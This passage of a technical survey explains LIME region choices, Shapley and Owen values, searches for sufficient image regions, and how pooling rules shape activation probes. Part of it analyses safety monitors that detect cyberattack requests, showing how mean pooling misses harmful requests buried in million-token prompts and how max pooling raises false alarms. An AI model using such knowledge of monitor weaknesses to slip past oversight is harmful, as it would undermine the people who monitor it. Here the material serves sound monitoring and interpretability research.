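4. Fit a linear model *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ᵈ*z*ᵈ that minimises the weighted squared error Σ π(*z*)(*g*(*z*) − *p*)², with an optional penalty for complexity.

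The coefficients *w*₁ to *w*ᵈ are the scores of the regions. The regression assumes that each region adds a fixed amount to the output, regardless of which other regions are visible. Researchers check this assumption with *R*², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the linear model reproduces. LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", but "local" is a loose description because a typical masked image lacks half of its regions if every region has an even chance of being hidden.

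### How the choice of regions changes LIME on scanned documents

Telnoff and colleagues tested how much LIME depends on the regions. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 320,000 scanned pages from RVL-CDIP, a collection with 16 document types. They explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three types with similar layouts that the network often confused. They varied the regions and used from 100 to 8,000 masked images, but kept the classifier, the black filler and the linear model the same.

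The regions were superpixels from Quickshift or SLIC, boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around the text, or cells of a regular grid. Some versions kept the text boxes whole and divided only the rest of the page into grid cells. Agreement in the table is the average rank correlation between repeated runs.

| Regions | Agreement | Local fit (*R*²) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
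|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes + one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes + 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes + 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
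| Text boxes + 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes + 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes alone did best on both insertion and deletion, although their insertion scores varied widely between documents (standard deviation 0.303). Quickshift had a low deletion score, which is good, but its insertion score was almost as low, which is bad. A random ordering of regions would give equal scores on average, because both tests would show the network random subsets of the page. Quickshift's ranking was therefore little better than chance. The network's confidence collapsed as soon as black fragments covered part of the page, regardless of which regions they covered.

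By the same reasoning, the ranking with one large background region was worse than chance, since its insertion score was lower than its deletion score. Yet it had the best local fit in the table. A linear model can evidently reproduce much of the network's behaviour on random masks and still rank the regions misleadingly.

The plain 4 × 4 grid was the most stable because it leaves LIME only 16 coefficients to estimate. Each cell covers a sixteenth of the page, so it may contain an invoice number, part of a table and a blank margin, and LIME gives them all the same score. Telnoff and colleagues suggest that this mixing explains the grid's weaker deletion score. They report that score as 0.389 in their discussion but 0.126 in their table, so the evidence for mixing is weaker than they imply.

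Finer grids separate the invoice number from the margin, but each piece then has a smaller effect on the output, while the random variation stays the same. Suppose the outputs for 1,000 masked images have a standard deviation of 0.2. Ignoring the weights, LIME estimates a region's coefficient roughly by comparing the 500 images that show the region with the 500 that hide it, which gives a standard error of about 0.013. A region that raises the output by 0.2 stands out clearly. If a finer grid divides that region into 20 pieces that each add 0.01, their ranking is largely random. Halving the error takes four times as many masked images. Telnoff and colleagues likewise found that agreement rose with the number of masked images, and rose more slowly when there were more regions.

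### Identification codes on the scanned pages

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME exposed the classifier's reliance on identification codes, which differ between document types. Earlier studies had found the same shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 pages by hand. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of them. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only 5 of those 15 pages, and on the other 10 its average rank was about 39. The code is small, so superpixels tend to merge it with the paper around it.

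This comparison favours the text boxes, because it covers only the 15 pages where they had ranked the code first. Telnoff and colleagues do not report how often SLIC found a code that the text boxes missed. Still, a reader who looked only at the top few superpixels would have missed the code on most of these pages.

### Why photographs gave a different result

Vandenhirtz and Vogt found that replacing SLIC with Watershed made almost no difference to their system, which learns to select regions of a photograph and classifies the image from those regions alone. On ImageNet-9, a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 94.4% with SLIC and 94.0% with Watershed, and the share of the selected area that lay on the object was 69.3% and 67.7% respectively. On COCO-10, a set of everyday scenes in ten classes, accuracy was 89.5% with SLIC and 90.1% with Watershed, and the share on the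 object was 47% with both.

Several differences between the studies may explain the contrast:

- SLIC and Watershed both follow visible edges, which in photographs often coincide with the outlines of objects. On a scanned page, the strongest edges surround individual letters, while the meaningful units are lines, tables and blocks of text.
- Vandenhirtz and Vogt kept the number of regions similar, whereas the document study compared 16 regions with several hundred.
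- Their classifier had learned from masked images, so hidden regions were familiar to it. Telnoff and colleagues explained a classifier trained on complete pages.
- They measured accuracy and overlap with the object, not agreement between repeated runs of LIME.

Neither study separates these causes. The document study would be easier to interpret if it had compared equal numbers of text boxes and superpixels. Text boxes also have an advantage unrelated to their shape. LIME presumably never blacks out the paper between them, so the masked pages look more natural.

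The ablation shows only that two similar superpixel methods, with similar numbers of regions, were interchangeable in one system. The choice of regions can still matter for photographs. Chen and colleagues found large differences between superpixels and object segments, and Telnoff and colleagues cite other work on natural images in which segmentation affected the quality of explanations.

### When the output needs two regions together

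Even with ideal borders, a region's effect may depend on which other regions are visible. Suppose a network recognises bicycles, and an image has four regions: the left wheel, the right wheel, the sky and the grass. The probability of "bicycle" is 0.9 if both wheels are visible and 0.1 otherwise, so showing both wheels raises the probability by 0.8. In a second network, either wheel is enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

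Shapley values are a popular way to divide such a joint effect. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine revealing the regions one at a time in random order. A region's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it appears:

φᵢ = Σ |*A*|!(*d* − |*A*| − 1)!/*d*! × (*f*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *f*(*A*))

The sum runs over all sets *A* of regions that do not include region *i*, and *f*(*A*) is the output when only *A* is visible. In the first network, a wheel changes the output only if the other wheel is already visible. This happens in half of all orders, so each wheel gets 0.4.

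| Method | Credit if both wheels are needed | Credit if either wheel is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one wheel | 0.8 each | 0 each |
| Show one wheel alone | 0 each | 0.8 each |
| Shapley values | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| LIME with equal weights | 0.4 each | 0.4 each |
| Merge the wheels into one region | 0.8 for the pair | 0.8 for the pair |

Hiding one wheel at a time suggests a total effect of 1.6 in the first network and 0 in the second. Shapley values always add up to the true total, but they are identical for the two networks, as are LIME's scores, even though the networks behave differently. LIME's linear model has an *R*² of 0.67 in both cases, which indicates that the regions interact but not whether they complete or duplicate each other. Comparing the first two rows does show which, but requires two scores per region.

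Merging the two wheels into one region gives the pair the correct total without any rule for dividing it, but hides whether both wheels are necessary. It also works only if the borders happen to put both wheels in the same region. A coarse grid might instead merge the left wheel with the sky and the right wheel with the grass. Each merged region would then get a Shapley value of 0.4, and the reader could not tell that the sky and the grass contributed nothing.

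### Shapley values for groups and nested groups

Computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every possible set of regions. The number of sets grows from 16 with four regions to about 563 trillion with 49, so Kernel SHAP samples some of them and estimates the values with a specially weighted linear regression. Grouping pixels into larger regions reduces the number of sets. These regions can be superpixels or the output of a segmentation model. EAC, a 2023 method included in Chen and colleagues' comparison, estimates Shapley values for segments produced by Segment Anything.

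Nested groups reduce the work further. The Owen value, a version of the Shapley value, first divides the credit among large groups and then divides each group's share among its members. It counts only the orders in which a group's members appear consecutively. With 49 regions in seven groups of seven, a region's score depends on which of the other six groups and which of the other six members of its own group are visible. This gives 2⁶ × 2⁶ = 4,096 combinations, compared with 2⁴⁸ for an ordinary Shapley value.

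The grouping affects the scores. Suppose the output rises by 0.6 only if a rider, a bicycle frame and a wheel are all visible. Ordinary Shapley values give each of them 0.2. If the frame and the wheel form one group and the rider another, each group gets 0.3, which leaves 0.15 each for the frame and the wheel. The network is the same in both cases, so a caption for such scores should state how the researcher grouped the regions.

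### A lower bound on the error of single scores

Giving each wheel a single score cannot fully describe the two-wheel network. If each wheel gets 0.4, the predicted fall from hiding one wheel is 0.4, but the actual fall is 0.8. If each gets 0.8, the prediction is right for hiding one wheel, but for hiding both it is 1.6 instead of 0.8. The absolute errors over all sets of wheels add up to 0.8 in both cases, and no other pair of scores gives a smaller total.

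You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, studied the same problem for any number of features. Their deletion error compares the actual fall from removing a set of features with the sum of those features' scores, and adds up the absolute differences over all possible sets. They proved a lower bound on this total under specific assumptions:

- Each feature is either 0 or 1, all of them are 1 in the input, and removing a feature sets it to 0.
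- The output is the product of all *d* features, so it is 1 only if every feature is present.
- An explanation gives each feature one score, and the score of a set is the sum of its members' scores.

For insertion, a single product causes little error, since scores of zero are wrong only for the complete set. You et al. therefore used a sum of two overlapping products. They split the features into three equal sets, then multiplied the features in the first and second sets to form one product and those in the second and third to form the other. They proved a lower bound on the total error of single scores for this function too.

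You et al. computed the bounds for 2 to 20 features, fitted an exponential curve, and conjectured that the total error grows exponentially. The theorems do not prove this growth rate. The total can also exaggerate the problem, because the number of sets doubles with each added feature. For deletion, the fitted curve gives a total error of about 185,000 at 20 features, but this is spread over more than a million sets, so the average is about 0.18 per set, compared with 0.25 for two features. The result shows that single scores cannot be exact for such functions, but not that the typical error grows with input size.

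You et al. proved that a polynomial with *m* groups of interacting features needs at most *m* group scores for zero insertion and deletion error. This requires that the groups match the interactions exactly and that every term becomes zero when any of its features is set to zero. A real image classifier is not such a polynomial, and nobody knows the right groups in advance.

The Sum-of-Parts system learns the groups instead. It selects up to 20 overlapping groups, each with 20% of the image patches, runs a trained classifier on each group separately, and adds up the weighted outputs. The scores therefore account exactly for the system's final output, but they don't exactly explain the original classifier. The system is also less accurate, with an error rate of 26.7% on a version of ImageNet, compared with 9.7% for the original classifier.

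### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

Another approach is to look for a small set of regions that preserves the prediction by itself. Shitole and colleagues, as cited by Chen and colleagues, define a minimal sufficient explanation as one that keeps at least 90% of the network's confidence on the full image. An image may have several such sets. If either wheel is enough for the network to predict "bicycle", each wheel is a valid explanation, and a summary that shows only one leaves out the other.

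Since 49 regions have too many subsets to test, LiMA builds a ranking step by step. At each step it tries adding each remaining region to those already chosen and keeps the one with the highest value of

20 × consistency + 5 × collaboration + 0.05 × confidence + 0.01 × effectiveness.

Consistency is high if the chosen regions alone produce the target response, and collaboration is high if hiding those regions removes the response. The two small terms favour confident predictions and regions that differ from one another.

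The two-wheel example shows why both large terms are useful. If both wheels are necessary, showing only one has no effect, so collaboration can identify the first wheel but consistency cannot. If either wheel is enough, consistency can identify the first wheel but collaboration cannot. On images misclassified by ImageBind, a model that links images with text and sound, LiMA's insertion score for the correct class was 0.468 with both terms, 0.295 without collaboration and 0.269 without consistency.

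A plain search over 49 regions evaluates 1,225 candidate sets. LiMA reduces this to 805 by also filling the ranking from the bottom, with regions that seem unimportant. On ImageBind, this cut the time per image from 32 to 20 seconds, but the insertion score fell from 0.810 to 0.746. Using 100 regions instead of 49 raised the score only to 0.749 and took 158 seconds. Extra regions mainly make LiMA slower because, unlike LIME, it does not estimate its scores from random masks.

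LiMA's insertion score on CLIP was 0.744, compared with 0.535 for RISE, a method that averages over random masks. The comparison is not entirely fair, because LiMA's two main terms closely resemble what the insertion and deletion tests measure. LiMA's high insertion score is therefore weaker evidence of faithfulness, as with Zhang and McMillan's optimised heatmaps.

### Searching for combinations directly

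A step-by-step search can also miss regions that are useful only in combination. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, address this with two methods. CoPAIR merges small regions into larger neighbouring groups, tests the groups singly and in pairs, and uses the best candidate to start a step-by-step search. TRACE looks for a set of exactly *k* small regions:

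1. Draw many random sets of *k* regions and run the network on each.
2. Keep the sets with the highest scores.
3. Make the regions that appear often in those sets more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds and return the best set found.

TRACE can find two wheels that are far apart if some of the random sets contain both. It does not prove that its answer is the best possible, and repeated runs can give different answers. On ResNet-101 with 64 regions per image, starting the step-by-step search from TRACE's set raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. CoPAIR slightly lowered the insertion score on that network but raised it from 0.668 to 0.704 on a version of CLIP.

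Gu and colleagues also used the sets to correct language models that had wrongly answered yes-or-no questions about images. Showing Qwen2.5-VL-3B only the regions that TRACE selected corrected its answer in 255 of 270 cases, compared with 228 for CoPAIR's larger groups. Gu and colleagues explain that large groups make the early search more stable by keeping pieces of evidence together, but also include redundant content, which fits the document study. Because the searches look for regions that support the correct answer, that answer must already be known. The method can therefore help to locate what misled a model, but it cannot correct unknown errors in use.

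The user of TRACE must also choose *k* in advance, although some images need more evidence than others. Vandenhirtz and Vogt's system instead reveals more regions until the classifier reaches a chosen level of certainty. On ImageNet-9, a level of 0.8 required 15% of the pixels on average and gave an accuracy of 87.1%, while a level of 0.99 required 30% and gave 94.4%. The size of a "smallest sufficient" set therefore depends on the chosen level of certainty, as well as on the image and the network.

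## Pooling activations over positions

Dividing an input into regions gives one score per region, but many tasks need a single score for the whole input. For example, a company that monitors a chatbot wants to know whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, even if the prompt is a million tokens long. Pooling replaces the values at all positions with one value. The values being pooled may be the activations of one channel or dictionary feature, or a probe's scores for each token. Pooling each channel reduces a feature map of *n* positions and *d* channels to *d* numbers. Grad-CAM pools gradients by averaging them over positions, which gives one weight per channel.

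### Common pooling rules

Let *s*₁ to *s*ₙ be the scores of the *n* tokens in a text, and *x*ⱼ the activation vector of token *j*.

| Rule | Formula | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/*n*) Σ *s*ⱼ | How much of the property does the text contain? |
| Maximum | max *s*ⱼ | Does the property occur anywhere? |
| Last token | *s*ₙ | What has the model gathered by the end? |
| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ exp(β*s*ⱼ)*s*ⱼ / Σ exp(β*s*ⱼ) | How strong is the property where it is strongest? |
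| Attention-weighted mean | Σ exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ)*s*ⱼ / Σ exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ) | How strong is it at the tokens that training has marked as relevant? |
| Maximum of rolling means | max over *t* of (1/*w*)(*s*ₜ₋w₊₁ + … + *s*ₜ) | Does any passage of *w* tokens have the property? |

The constant β sets how much more weight the softmax gives to high scores. The result is the plain mean when β = 0 and approaches the maximum as β grows. Attention weighting takes its weights from a learned vector *q* instead of the scores, so a token can have a large weight and a low score.

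Last-token pooling relies on the model to summarise the sequence, since attention lets the last position draw on all earlier ones. But each position holds only a compressed and filtered version of its context, and *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that pooling over the whole sequence can recover information that no single position keeps.

Suppose texts A and B each have 1,000 tokens. One token in A scores 8 and the rest score 0, while every token in B scores 0.05.

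| Rule | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| Maximum | 8 | 0.05 |
| Last token (if the 8 comes earlier) | 0 | 0.05 |
| Softmax-weighted mean, β = 1 | 5.99 | 0.05 |
| Maximum of rolling means, *w* = 10 | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The mean ranks B higher and the maximum ranks A higher. The mean's ranking is right if the score measures formal tone, since B is the more formal text, but a monitor that scores requests for malware should flag A. The rolling mean also ranks A higher, as long as the window is shorter than 160 tokens.

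If text A grows to a million tokens and the additional tokens all score 0, the maximum is still 8, but the mean falls to 0.000008. The softmax-weighted mean falls to 0.024, below text B's score. The high-scoring token has almost 3,000 times the weight of any other token, but the other tokens together outweigh it.

### False alarms in long texts

The maximum has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. Suppose the scores are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The share of scores above a level *x* falls roughly as exp(−*x*²/2), so a text of *n* tokens has about *n* × exp(−*x*²/2) of them. This number reaches one at

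*x* = √(2 ln *n*),

which is therefore a rough estimate of the maximum. It gives 3.7 for 1,000 tokens and 5.3 for a million. The true averages are slightly lower, at about 3.2 and 4.9.

This growth is slow, but it can make a threshold chosen on short texts useless on long ones. With a threshold of 4, a text of 1,000 noisy tokens gives a false alarm about 3% of the time. A text of a million tokens has about 32 scores above 4, so a false alarm is almost certain. Noise affects the mean much less, since the mean's standard deviation is only 1/√*n*. For 1,000 tokens this is 0.03, which is still larger than text A's mean of 0.008, so the mean would not detect text A reliably either.

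A rolling mean makes evidence spread over several tokens easier to detect, but evidence in a single token harder to detect. Averaging *w* independent scores divides the standard deviation by √*w*, so with a window of 10 the highest rolling mean in a million noisy tokens is at most about 5.3/√10 = 1.7. Ten consecutive tokens that each score about 3 clearly exceed this, although none would stand out individually against a maximum of 5.3. A single token with a score of 8 adds only 0.8 to its window's mean, too little to distinguish it from noise. The window should therefore be about as long as the passage that contains the evidence. Neighbouring tokens in real text often have similar scores, so averaging removes less noise than this calculation suggests.

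### Short training texts and million-token prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested how well several pooling rules carry over from short texts to very long ones. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The attack prompts used for training had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long test, the researchers put other harmful and harmless requests into prompts filled with whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful request appeared at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository.

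They set each probe's threshold on short prompts and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The table shows the results on the long prompts.

| Pooling rule | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long texts as well | 1.34% | 1.17% |

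MultiMax uses several learned scoring vectors, called heads. It takes the maximum over all tokens for each head and adds up these maxima:

score = Σ over heads *h* of max over *j* of (*v*ₕ·*y*ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation vector of token *j* after a small neural network has transformed it. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted mean in each window of 10 tokens and then takes the maximum over all windows.

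On short attacks, the mean probe missed only 13.69% and the attention probe 9.98%, so most of their failures on long prompts come from the change in length. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting causes too many alarms on long texts, but in their results it raised no false alarms and missed most attacks, as the softmax calculation above would predict. MultiMax did raise false alarms, as one would expect from a maximum, and a version with 20 heads raised them on 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

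The mean probe was linear, while the others first passed the activations through a small network, so pooling may not explain all of the mean probe's disadvantage. The attention and MultiMax probes are easier to compare because both use such a network. The test also favours taking a maximum, because each harmful request appears in one place among unrelated code. An attack spread thinly over many files would be harder for a ten-token window to detect.

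Training the attention probe on long texts corrected most of its errors but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the accelerators' memory, so the system had to keep moving data in and out. The rolling-window probe had nearly the same error rates without training on long texts.

### How averaging weakens the training signal

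Pooling also affects what a probe learns during training. Training adjusts the probe's weights along the gradient, which averaging shrinks if only a few tokens carry the evidence. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) proved a bound on this effect for detectors of hallucinations, which are false statements in a language model's answers.

Their detector computes learned features *u*ᵢⱼ = ReLU(*W*ⱼ·*h*ᵢ), where *h*ᵢ is the activation vector of token *i* and *W*ⱼ holds the weights of feature *j*. It pools each feature over the *T* tokens and adds up the results with weights *w*ⱼ to get a logit *z*. The two pooling rules give different gradients for *W*ⱼ:

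- With the maximum, the gradient is *w*ⱼ*h*ᵢ for the one token at which the feature is strongest.
- With the mean, it is *w*ⱼ/*T* times the sum of *h*ᵢ over all tokens on which the feature is active.

If a feature is active on one token out of 1,000, the second gradient is the first divided by 1,000. The theorem extends this to all the features together:

‖∇*z*max‖² / ‖∇*z*mean‖² ≥ 1 / Σ πⱼαⱼ²κⱼ²

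Here αⱼ is the share of tokens on which feature *j* is active, and πⱼ is the feature's share of the squared gradient under max pooling. κⱼ is the length of the longest activation vector among the feature's active tokens, divided by the length of the vector at its strongest token. If every feature is active on 5% of the tokens and every κⱼ is 1, the ratio is at least 400, so the gradient under max pooling is at least 20 times as long. If every κⱼ were 20, the bound would fall to 1 and would no longer show that max pooling gives a longer gradient.

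The theorem compares the two rules at the same weights and for one answer at a time, so it does not describe a whole training run. A larger gradient does not necessarily speed up learning, because Fujikawa and Sato trained with Adam, an optimiser that largely cancels differences in overall gradient size. The theorem applies to both factual and false answers, so the maximum strengthens the signal from accidental peaks as well as from real evidence.

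In experiments with three language models and four sets of questions, max pooling beat mean pooling in all 12 combinations. The average gains were 1.5 to 2.1 points of AUC, the probability (in percent) that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. The answers were short, averaging 6 to 35 tokens.

Dilution should be worse in long answers, but the evidence is mixed. On answers with a median of about 740 tokens, the maximum scored 0.783 and the mean 0.759 on an 8-billion-parameter model, but both scored 0.739 on a 70-billion-parameter model. The labels may partly explain this, because an answer counted as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities lacked support, and the mean is suited to measuring how much of an answer is unsupported.

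### Pooling before or after extracting features

Max pooling lost its advantage when Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw activations before computing the features, and it did worse than mean pooling in 9 of the 12 combinations. Mean pooling scored almost the same in either order.

Taking each channel's maximum over positions can produce a vector that never occurred at any position. If one token has the activations (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), the maximum is (1, 1). A detector that requires both channels to be active would respond to this vector, even though no token activated both. The maximum also depends on the basis used to represent the activations. Rotating all the activation vectors rotates their mean, but the vector of maxima generally doesn't rotate with them. This matters in the residual stream, where a single channel need not mean anything.

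If the score is linear and the pooling is a mean, scoring each position and then averaging gives the same result as averaging the activations and then scoring. For other combinations, the order can change the result, so a description of a pooled summary should state which step came first.

### What an average cannot distinguish

Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, examined sentence vectors, which search engines and similar tools use to compare texts. Most such vectors are averages over tokens. Tehenan and colleagues write each token's vector as a weighted sum of learned directions *d*ₖ, so the sentence vector *s* is

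*s* = Σ *z̄*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where *z̄*ₖ is the average activation of direction *k*. If a sentence has ten tokens, a direction with activation 0.5 on every token and a direction with activation 5 on a single token both average 0.5. The first could represent the sentence's general topic and the second a single name, but the sentence vector does not show the difference.

Tehenan and colleagues rank the directions by their contribution *a*ₖ = *z̄*ₖ⟨*d*ₖ, *s*⟩, which is each direction's average activation times its alignment with the whole sentence vector. This shows which directions dominate the vector, but because it uses the same averages, it also doesn't distinguish steady directions from occasional ones. Storing the maximum next to the mean would distinguish the two. Covariance pooling, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* also describes, records how the channels vary together over the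 sequence. For a model with 4,096 channels, however, the full covariance matrix has about 16.8 million entries, more than most feature maps contain.

Averaging can also add irrelevant information. Some experiments compare two copies of a statement that differ only in a final "Yes" or "No". In a language model, a token cannot affect earlier positions, so the copies' activations differ only at the last token. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that the difference between their means is therefore the last-token difference divided by the number of tokens. Measurements on 5,030 items matched this almost exactly. For a 40-token statement, averaging shrinks the difference to a fortieth, and the only information it adds is the statement's length, which a probe may learn to use.

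### Results that vary with the task

No pooling method has been generally best in comparisons on texts of ordinary length. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, and last-token pooling did consistently badly. The maximum and the rolling mean did well mainly on a set of medical dialogues. McKenzie and colleagues explain that judging the stakes often requires the whole conversation, whereas specific words may be enough in the medical dialogues. A small part of the text can also be enough to reveal a cyberattack request in a code repository, which may be why the mean failed on Gemini but did well here.

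Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, looked for environmental, social and governance topics in financial sentences. The last token's activations gave the best accuracy for environmental topics, and the maximum over positions gave the best accuracy for social and governance topics. They placed each sentence inside a prompt that asked about the topic, which makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at the last position. On governance topics, varying the prompt's wording across seven versions changed the accuracy of last-token probes by 3 to 5 percentage points.

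Another test used paragraphs of ten sentences, with varying numbers of sentences on the topic. The mean-pooled score tracked the number of on-topic sentences best, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.93. The pooling rules that had given the best accuracy on single sentences reached only 0.61 to 0.89. The best rule for detecting a topic may therefore be poor at measuring how much of a text is about that topic.

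*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 19 pooling rules, 17 concepts and three language models. A window-based rule called hierarchical pooling had the highest average AUC, at 0.7799, compared with 0.7640 for the last token. The plain mean was also in the top group. The difference looks small partly because some concepts were easy for every rule and others were near chance for all of them. On concepts of medium difficulty, hierarchical pooling led the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. Almost all the passages had 300 to 500 tokens, so the ranking may not hold for much longer texts. The method of computing a concept's direction from the activations mattered more than the pooling rule, with an effect of 0.15 compared with 0.016.

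A probe should be trained and used with the same pooling rule. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language* (2026) reports that directions fitted at the last token did worse in every case when the researchers applied them to all tokens and took the maximum. The experiment did not include directions fitted on all tokens, so it does not show that the maximum is a bad rule.

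Learning the weights does not guarantee better results. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), attention pooling did worse than the plain mean, especially on long answers. An attention probe must learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them, and it has little data to learn from when one class has few examples.

### Tokens with very large activations

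Some tokens have activations far larger than all the others, called massive activations. According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), they occur in a few channels that hardly depend on the input, and at tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, where the first token's activations suddenly grow and become nearly the same for every input.

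A single such token can dominate a mean. Suppose a channel has the value 1 at ordinary tokens and 1,000 at the first token. The mean is about 11 for a text of 100 tokens and about 2 for a text of 1,000, so the pooled value mostly reflects the text's length. The first token also makes unrelated texts look alike. If the ordinary tokens of two 100-token texts average to perpendicular vectors of length 1, their cosine similarity is 0. If the means also include the same first token, whose vector has length 1,000 and is perpendicular to both averages, the similarity rises to about 0.99. Taking the maximum is even worse in the affected channel, because it always returns the first token's value.

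The simplest remedy is to run the model as usual but leave the first token out of the mean. In many models this is a special beginning-of-sequence token added before the text, and removing it from the input would change the computation that the summary should describe. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that without this token, the massive activations disappeared from three Gemma models and became smaller in newer Gemma 3 models. All the Gemma models also predicted text less well without it.

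Both the special token and the first position contribute to unusual attention. When *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the special token to the 16th position, both that token and the new first token received unusual attention. A researcher who moves or repeats the special token may therefore need to exclude more than one position from pooling.

In vision transformers, position alone does not identify these tokens. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) marks a patch as suspect if the class token attends to it at least as much as to itself. It also reports that other tokens can take the place of the original massive tokens when those are absent. Running the model normally and then leaving the massive tokens out of the mean avoids this problem.

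Another option is to scale every token's vector to length 1 before averaging, so that the first of 100 tokens contributes only a hundredth of the total weight. This also removes any useful information in the lengths. Standardising each channel over a dataset makes channels easier to compare, but the first token's large values remain large compared with other tokens' values in the same channel.

### Document summaries from SAE features

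An SAE gives a short list of features for every token, which is still too much to read for a long document. Pooling combines these lists into one. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run each document through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, and keep each feature's maximum activation over all tokens. Most of the features have a label in plain English, so the result works as an index of the document's contents.

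To compare two sets of documents, Jiang and colleagues count the share of documents in which each feature is active and list the features with the largest differences. On chatbot answers, this comparison suggested that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models. A language model that checked the answers individually found a difference of 20 percentage points. Using language models to find the differences directly from the texts cost two to eight times as much and produced smaller differences on average. The method can also find features that tend to occur together. The researchers planted ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The pooled features revealed the combination, while a language model that read the texts found it only on some attempts.

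Counting a feature as present after a single active token makes the result depend on document length again. If a feature fires by accident on one token in 1,000, it appears in about 10% of 100-token documents and 86% of 2,000-token ones. A model that writes longer answers would then seem to have more of almost every property. Jiang and colleagues limited their texts to fewer than 2,048 tokens, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

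Other projects add up the activations instead. *Latent Terms* (2026) uses the sums to search documents, and reports that the maximum was slightly but consistently worse, probably because it ignores repeated weaker activations. *SAE-FiRE* (2025) sums features over transcripts of company earnings calls, cut off at 20,000 tokens, to predict surprises in the companies' results. A sum counts repeated activations, but it also grows with the length of the text. A feature with an activation of 0.01 on each of 20,000 tokens has a sum of 200, four times that of a feature that activates once at 50.

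*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reduces such background by keeping only the *N* strongest features of each token before summing them across tokens. This drops any feature that ranks just below the cut-off at every token, even if its total would have been high. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) stores both the mean and the maximum of each feature, separately for a problem and its solution. The resulting summary is longer, but it distinguishes features that are steadily active from those that peak once.

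Another option is to pool before applying the SAE. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) averages the activations of a passage and trains an SAE on these averages, so that each passage gets one short list of features. The order matters because SAE features usually have a threshold. For example, a feature might need an input of at least 1 to fire, and get 5 from one token out of ten and 0 from the others. Applying the SAE first and then averaging gives the feature a mean activation of 0.5. Averaging first gives it an input of 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the feature is missing from the summary. Pooling first therefore suits themes that run through a passage better than single names or words.

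The last token is still the best choice for some questions. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) measured how many SAE features are shared by two sentences that have the same meaning but differ in language or script. Only last-token pooling cleanly separated these pairs from unrelated sentences. Max pooling gave an overlap close to 100%, and the overlap under mean pooling varied erratically from layer to layer.

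### Pooling over units instead of positions

Pooling can also combine values across units, such as the features of an SAE, rather than across positions. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, score an SAE using 5,000 pairs of contrasting stories, each pair about one subject. They average every feature over the tokens of each story, which gives the vectors *V*₁ and *V*₂. They then compute the differences |*V*₁ − *V*₂|, rescale them and take the largest. Only the averaging pools over positions. The maximum is taken over features and picks the one that best separates the two stories, so a high score does not mean that any particular token had a strong activation.

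A second score is the largest deviation of *V*₁ + *V*₂ from its average over all story pairs. Gulko and colleagues add the two scores and subtract a quarter of a measure of how many features are active. The combined score ranked 77% of SAE pairs in the same order as the automated label scores in *SAEBench*, but they chose the factor of a quarter to maximise this agreement.

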